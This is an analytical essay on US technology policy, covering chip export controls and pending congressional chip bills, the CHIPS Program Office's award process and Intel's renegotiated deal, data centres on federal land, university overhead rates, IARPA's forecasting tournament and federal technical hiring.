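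The bill may be weaker than it sounds. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by someone with no legal training, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Under that version, Commerce would have up to a year to require a security mechanism, and could choose periodic inspections instead of signals from the chip. Rehman argues that inspections should be random, because a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. This seems right, and Commerce could require random inspections when it writes the rule. Location checks also wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia over the internet, since the chips would be where they should be.

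Ball's broadest proposal was a single licensing rule for the whole world. Biden's "diffusion" rule of January 2025 had attempted this by sorting countries into three groups, with few limits for close allies, caps for most others and a ban for countries such as China. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply. Ball thought the groups were strange and had offended people. He would have kept the global licence but removed the groups, ensured that most AI computing power stayed in the United States, and favoured American companies to build data centres elsewhere. That would make the rules more predictable for chipmakers and foreign governments. However, a country that hoped to build its own data centres might be just as offended by the preference for American builders.

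### Promoting American AI and restricting it

Kratsios says technology policy has two tasks, to "protect" American technology from rivals and to "promote" it abroad. During the first Trump administration, American officials asked other governments not to buy Huawei's 5G mobile equipment, but had no complete American alternative to offer at a similar price. Kratsios does not want to repeat this with AI.

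The AI export programme is meant to be the alternative. Under Trump's July 2025 order, groups of companies propose the packages and name the countries they want to sell to. Federal agencies can help with loans, guarantees and insurance. No priority package had been publicly named by late August 2026, so foreign governments were still waiting for the offer Kratsios wanted to make.

Many of those governments also want control over their own AI. A country can buy an American package, keep the data centre on its own soil and still depend on Washington for replacement chips and access to the models. American exports are easier to promote if buyers believe this access is safe, but the US government has to be able to cut it off to protect the technology.

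The June 2026 action against Anthropic showed that risk was real. According to Lawfare's October analysis, Commerce used export controls on 12 June to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Export controls had mostly determined who could buy American hardware, but here Commerce used them to take a product off the market in an afternoon. Commerce can also restrict chips quickly by sending one company a letter imposing a licence requirement, as it did with the H20. But customers can keep using chips they already have, whereas they lose access to an online model as soon as it is withdrawn.

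### Congress takes some of the decision back

Harrell told Statecraft that he wanted Congress to be more active in economic policy towards China, and it has been. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the licence records in November. By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put three chip measures into the annual defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. The bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

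One of the three is the Chip Security Act. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and would give their governments 150 days to align their own controls with American ones. Negotiators softened it to let ASML still service restricted machines in China with American permission. Restricting these machines is the part of Huang's strategy that both sides of the chip debate can support, although it costs American allies more than it costs Nvidia. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China.

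The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also cover Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in foreign data centres. For other advanced chips, such as the H200, Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. A president could still trade chips for rare earths, but only with Congress's knowledge.

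## How government funds, permits and staffs technology programmes

The CHIPS Program Office began in September 2022 with one employee, Mike Schmidt, and $39 billion to award to companies that would build chip factories in the United States. By January 2025 it had signed contracts for most of the money. Schmidt, investment chief Todd Fisher and operations chief Sara Meyers explain how the office did this in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?* They go into more detail in their newsletter, Factory Settings.

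Congress passed the CHIPS Act because the US share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The country made none of the most advanced chips.

### How the office chose its awards

The office could spend 2% of its money, $780 million, on administration. Meyers assumed Schmidt was wrong when he told her this at her job interview. About 30 people on loan from elsewhere in the Commerce Department helped at the start, and the staff eventually reached 180. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, recruited people herself and met the founders every week.

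Raimondo had promised to publish the rules for applicants within six months. Writing them took three months and negotiating them with other agencies took another three. NASA wanted the rules to say that the office would fund chipmaking in space. Schmidt's team replied that the law required the factories to be in America.

The awards worked like grants, but the office legally made them under other transaction authority, a flexible power that Ruiz says many officials don't know they have. In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), Schmidt said the office could have started negotiating with Intel and TSMC immediately instead of running a formal process first. He thinks the process took extra time but made the negotiations fairer and gave the office some political protection. Fisher added that it drew in companies the office might otherwise have missed, such as Amkor, which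 packages finished chips.

Many grant programmes give each application a numerical score and fund those that score highest. The CHIPS office set a minimum standard in six categories, gave the most weight to economic and national security, and otherwise used its judgment. Schmidt worried that under a points system TSMC might fall short for an unforeseen reason, and the office would have to change its rules to fund the company.

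An investment committee then worked out how much money would make each project worthwhile for the company. In a simplified example with invented figures, a fab costs $10 billion and earns $840 million a year indefinitely. The company wants a 12% return, so the fab is worth $7 billion to it ($840 million divided by 0.12), and the company needs $3 billion of help. The separate 25% tax credit for chip factories supplies $2.5 billion, which leaves the office to provide $500 million, or 5% of the cost. In reality the office usually paid 5% to 15%. Schmidt called the calculation as much art as science, and companies had a reason to make their projects look less profitable than they were.

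The makers of the most advanced chips together asked for about $75 billion and got about $25 billion. They were hard to bargain with because they could build elsewhere. Fisher mainly wanted TSMC to build three fabs in Arizona. He thought a company that had built three would almost certainly build a fourth, so the office did not need to pay for it.

This much discretion could easily lead to favouritism or coercion. Schmidt recalled a company negotiating with his office while it had business before the export control bureau, BIS. Linking the two would have made it easier to get a bigger investment. The department's general counsel said "We don't do that", and the office kept the two matters separate. Schmidt now wonders whether they were "a little too precious". He also said that no law protected the office's independence. A later team could drop the practice without breaking any programme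 rule.

### Intel's award, from application to payment

| Date | What happened | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Intel submitted the last of its applications | |
| Late November 2023 | The office sent draft terms, and Fisher flew to California to discuss them with Intel's chief executive | |
| 20 March 2024 | The two sides announced preliminary terms | Up to $8.5 billion, plus loans |
| 26 November 2024 | Commerce announced the final award | Up to $7.9 billion |
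| August 2025 | The Trump administration exchanged the unpaid money for shares | $5.7 billion of the award |

Under the contract, Intel was paid only after it met milestones on its fabs. By August 2025 it had received about $2.2 billion. The new deal combined the $5.7 billion still owed with $3.2 billion from a related defence programme, and the government got 9.9% of the company.

The new contract also released Intel from its milestones. Six months earlier, Intel had delayed its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing demand. The old contract would have let the government withhold money until Intel built. The government now profits if Intel's shares rise, and it can buy another 5% of the company cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business. That option discourages Intel from selling its factories but does little to make it finish them.

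### What slowed the office down

Critics, including the journalist Ezra Klein, called the programme an "everything bagel" because it asked chipmakers for things like childcare plans. Schmidt said he spent hundreds of hours negotiating with companies and perhaps 30 minutes of that on childcare. He had an interest in saying so, but the Congressional Research Service supports him. It attributed delays to uncertainty about federal money, shortages of skilled workers, weak customer demand and environmental review.

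The money took the longest to negotiate, followed by the contracts. Federal agreements usually let the government stop payments or reclaim money in many circumstances, and companies investing billions wanted more certainty. Schmidt and Fisher spent days at TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan going through the clauses. A government lawyer even had to explain the Fly America Act, which prevents recipients from spending federal money on foreign airlines. When Schmidt asked how the contract compared with Japan's, TSMC's lawyer said there was no contract with Japan. The lawyer said the company sent proof of its investment and Japan paid. Schmidt suspected this made Japan's system sound simpler than it is, but he would still advise the next team to list all the protections the government usually wants and drop a quarter to a half of them at the start.

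The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931, which requires contractors on federally funded construction to pay the local going rate for each trade, caused a problem the founders had not foreseen. The office had encouraged companies to start building before they had awards, and it often funded part of a first fab to gain leverage over the next two. But once a company accepted money for a fab, the law also covered work already done on it. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rescind Davis Bacon* (2026), Schmidt said a company might have to trace 20,000 workers who had already left, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

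Marginal Revolution argues for repealing the law and suggests, without giving data, that each extra dollar for workers may have cost companies two or more. Rajesh Nayak, a former Labor Department official, defends the law in *Why Prevailing Wages Matter for Abundance*. Nayak says most research finds that such laws don't significantly raise construction costs, and that the Energy Department made compliance manageable with a central system. These are good arguments against repeal, but most contractors know the wage rules before they start work. Nayak accepts that back pay is Schmidt's strongest complaint, but replies that without it companies could avoid the law by taking their subsidy late. That reason is weak here because the government had asked the companies to start early. Congress could exempt work done before an award in such cases and leave the rest of the law unchanged.

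In 2024 Congress also exempted many CHIPS projects from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions and lets opponents sue if the study is inadequate. Micron's New York project still needed a review because it would fill in more than 200 acres of wetland.

### Whether it worked

Schmidt told Statecraft that the office had awarded $34 billion. The Congressional Research Service counts $30.7 billion for 19 companies, plus $5.5 billion in loans. The difference between the $34 billion and the $30.7 billion may be the defence money for Intel. Another 12 companies had preliminary terms but no final award by June 2026. One was Microchip, whose $162 million deal was the second the office announced.

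The founders also point to more than $600 billion in announced investment, and Fisher expects the United States to make 20% of the world's most advanced logic chips by 2030. TSMC is already making them in Arizona and has moved its second fab there forward by a year, but Micron has postponed its first New York fab to 2030. Schmidt acknowledged to ChinaTalk that the AI boom would have led companies to build many fabs somewhere, but he credits the law with bringing more of them to America. His claim is reasonable, though it is hard to say how much his office contributed, since the tax credit was also large and most of the big customers are American.

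Fisher most regrets having no way to create demand beyond urging companies such as Apple and Nvidia to buy from American factories. Schmidt would now use tax credits by default and save negotiated awards for special cases. The current tax credit, which Congress has raised to 35%, covers only factories that begin construction before 31 December 2026. Both Fisher and Schmidt doubt that another office could repeat what theirs did, because it relied on unusual people working punishing hours.

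### Where to build data centres

Kratsios told Statecraft that building data centres involves federal permits, state and local approval, and federal land. The administration has the most control over federal permits. Trump's July 2025 order made large projects eligible for an existing fast-track process, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Kratsios said many bottlenecks are at the state and local level, where his office can do little except explain to states why the projects matter.

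Federal land is more contentious. Ball told Statecraft that a lack of land does not limit construction, and that he was pleased the Trump administration had put less emphasis on land than Biden's had. IFP agrees that land is plentiful, but values federal sites because one authority can approve a project there and the government can demand something in return.

The Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* argues that AI companies spend too little on protecting their models from foreign spies because any company that stops to do it properly may fall behind. It proposes that the government offer faster permits and help with power to companies that agree to stronger security. Companies would value the speed because waiting for a grid connection can cost far more than the power itself. The paper estimates that a data centre costs about $11,250 a year for each advanced chip, with electricity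 making up only 5% of that. A new transmission line takes ten years on average.

Ball was more comfortable with IFP's version than with others, but he distrusted the lease because, he said, a government landlord can put whatever it likes in the contract. A new administration renegotiated Intel's signed award after nine months, which gives his concern some support. But a company that builds on private land gets faster permits without making any security promises. The Energy Department tried IFP's approach in September 2025, when it asked for bids to build at its Idaho laboratory and required a security plan.

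Federal land has since become more important than Ball expected. NOTUS's *Trump Administration Announces Another Data Center on Federal Land* describes a site in Paducah, Kentucky, where the government once enriched uranium, and a planned 10-gigawatt data centre in southern Ohio. Such sites often already have heavy power lines, and building on them lets developers avoid local zoning fights. Ordinary public land is harder to use, and environmental groups and residents are challenging one project in Nevada. Representative Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, has introduced a bill to ban AI data centres on all federal land.

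In 2025 Ball said one of his most confident predictions was that opposition to AI would come as local resistance to data centres rather than new regulation. In November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly all the local ballot measures on them, according to Political Wire.

Ball was right about the resistance but wrong to rule out regulation, because the White House began testing advanced models in 2026 and members of Congress proposed a regulator. He could reply that officials were responding to what the models could do, not to public anger. The local votes may not be about AI either. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and they might object to a large factory for the same reasons. If Ball's forecast is right, though, it weakens his case on land, because sites where towns can't refuse data centres become more useful as more towns refuse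 them.

### Paying for research

Kratsios told Statecraft that universities should not have a monopoly on federal research money, and that focused research organizations, which are set up to solve one scientific problem, should be able to compete for it. He also wants faster grants. At the same conference, Caleb Watney, then at IFP, argued that the country may rely too heavily on grants for individual projects.

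Kratsios was most excited about using AI for science. Language models are trained mostly on the public internet, but much scientific data is scattered and private. The Energy and Commerce Departments hold some of it. A month later Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which is meant to train scientific models on federal data. This was a more direct use of federal power than most of the AI Action Plan, because the government already owned the data and the laboratories.

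The argument over university funding is mostly about overhead, the costs of buildings, laboratories, safety staff and administration that many projects share. Each university negotiates a rate with the government and adds it to its grants. In February 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried to cap the rate at 15%, which it said would save more than $4 billion a year. A federal court blocked the cap that April, and an appeals court upheld the decision in January 2026.

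Pierre Azoulay, Dan Gross and Bhaven Sampat compared the indirect-cost rates that more than 350 institutions had negotiated with what NIH actually paid them. The negotiated rates averaged a little under 60%, but the payments came to only about 40% of direct research costs, largely because the rates don't apply to some direct costs, such as equipment and tuition. If a project has $100,000 of direct costs and $30,000 of that is excluded, a 60% rate applies to the other $70,000 and brings in $42,000. Under the 15% cap, the university would get $10,500.

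They found that the institutions with the most to lose were often those whose research had contributed most to patents and new drugs. This undermines the idea that a high rate is a sign of waste, though it doesn't prove that the cap would prevent similar drugs from being developed, because a rich university might make up some of the money. Kratsios said that everyone, including the universities, knows the current system is broken. Even if that is true, it doesn't justify setting the cap at 15%. University groups have proposed charging more of these costs directly to each project, and Kratsios said in October 2025 that the White House was considering their recommendations.

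Jason Matheny's old agency, IARPA, funded research very differently. In 2011 it began a forecasting tournament that Matheny had designed before he became director. Five teams answered the same questions about world events, and IARPA scored them once the answers were known. In the simplest version of this scoring, a forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance is penalized 0.04 if it happens (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8 squared). Someone who always says 50% is always penalized 0.25, so a forecaster has to be both confident and right to do much better.

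The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a team that recruited thousands of volunteers and did so well that IARPA dropped the other teams after two years. The team beat the agency's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Part of its advantage came from how it combined forecasts rather than from the volunteers' skill.

IARPA relied on the kind of numerical scoring that the CHIPS office rejected, and both were probably right. Forecasts about next year can be scored next year, and forecasters can be compared because they can all answer the same question. Scoring was less suited to chip factories because they take years to build and there was no other company like TSMC to compare it with. Most basic research is also slow and hard to compare, although an agency could still run more contests where results come quickly.

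### Hiring people who know the technology

Kratsios said hiring technical staff was one of the main things he wished the government did better. The law sets much of the process, and most managers cannot simply pick a talented person and offer them a job. His own office also bars its staff from owning shares in technology companies. The rule prevents obvious conflicts of interest, but it is hard on people whose savings are in start-up shares that may be hard to sell. The White House has been more flexible with some people, giving David Sacks, its part-time AI adviser, a waiver that let him keep some of his investments.

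The CHIPS office hired faster than the government average while staying within the law. Meyers told Statecraft that Congress let the office hire up to 25 people at salaries above those of senior civil servants. The federal personnel office also gave it special powers to choose candidates directly, which she had never had before in 16 years in government. Hiring someone took an average of 67 days, against an official target of 80 and a government average of about 101.

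The department's inspector general agreed that the office had exceeded its hiring goals but criticized it for having no comprehensive workforce plan. Meyers thought this criticism was absurd, and for the first year it probably was. But most of the people brought in from the private sector have now left, and somebody has to check whether companies reach milestones due as late as 2033, so a plan for replacing staff would have been useful.

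The government is now trying to hire technologists in groups. In December 2025 it launched Tech Force, which aims to place 1,000 early-career people in agencies for two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*. These jobs are close to the temporary postings that Kratsios wanted. The programme may help less with jobs like Fisher's, where the office needed someone with enough experience to negotiate with Intel's chief executive.

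On their Statecraft panel, Sam Hammond and Jennifer Pahlka discussed whether AI makes the debate about government capacity obsolete. In his essays, Hammond has argued that AI will let people and companies produce applications, complaints and lawsuits much faster than agencies can handle them, so agencies will have to change quickly or lose their functions to others. Pahlka has written that the rules that make it hard for agencies to hire people and buy software will also make it hard to adopt AI. Ruiz, who credits Pahlka with shaping his view, told Statecraft readers that officials will keep behaving like bureaucrats as long as the rules require it.

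Pahlka seems closer to being right, at least for now. AI could have helped chipmakers with Davis-Bacon by matching old payroll records to the correct wage rates, of which there are more than 130,000. But it could not have exempted work that the government had asked companies to start early. Hammond's argument becomes stronger as AI gets cheaper, because an agency that can't change its rules will still have to answer everyone who uses AI to write to it.
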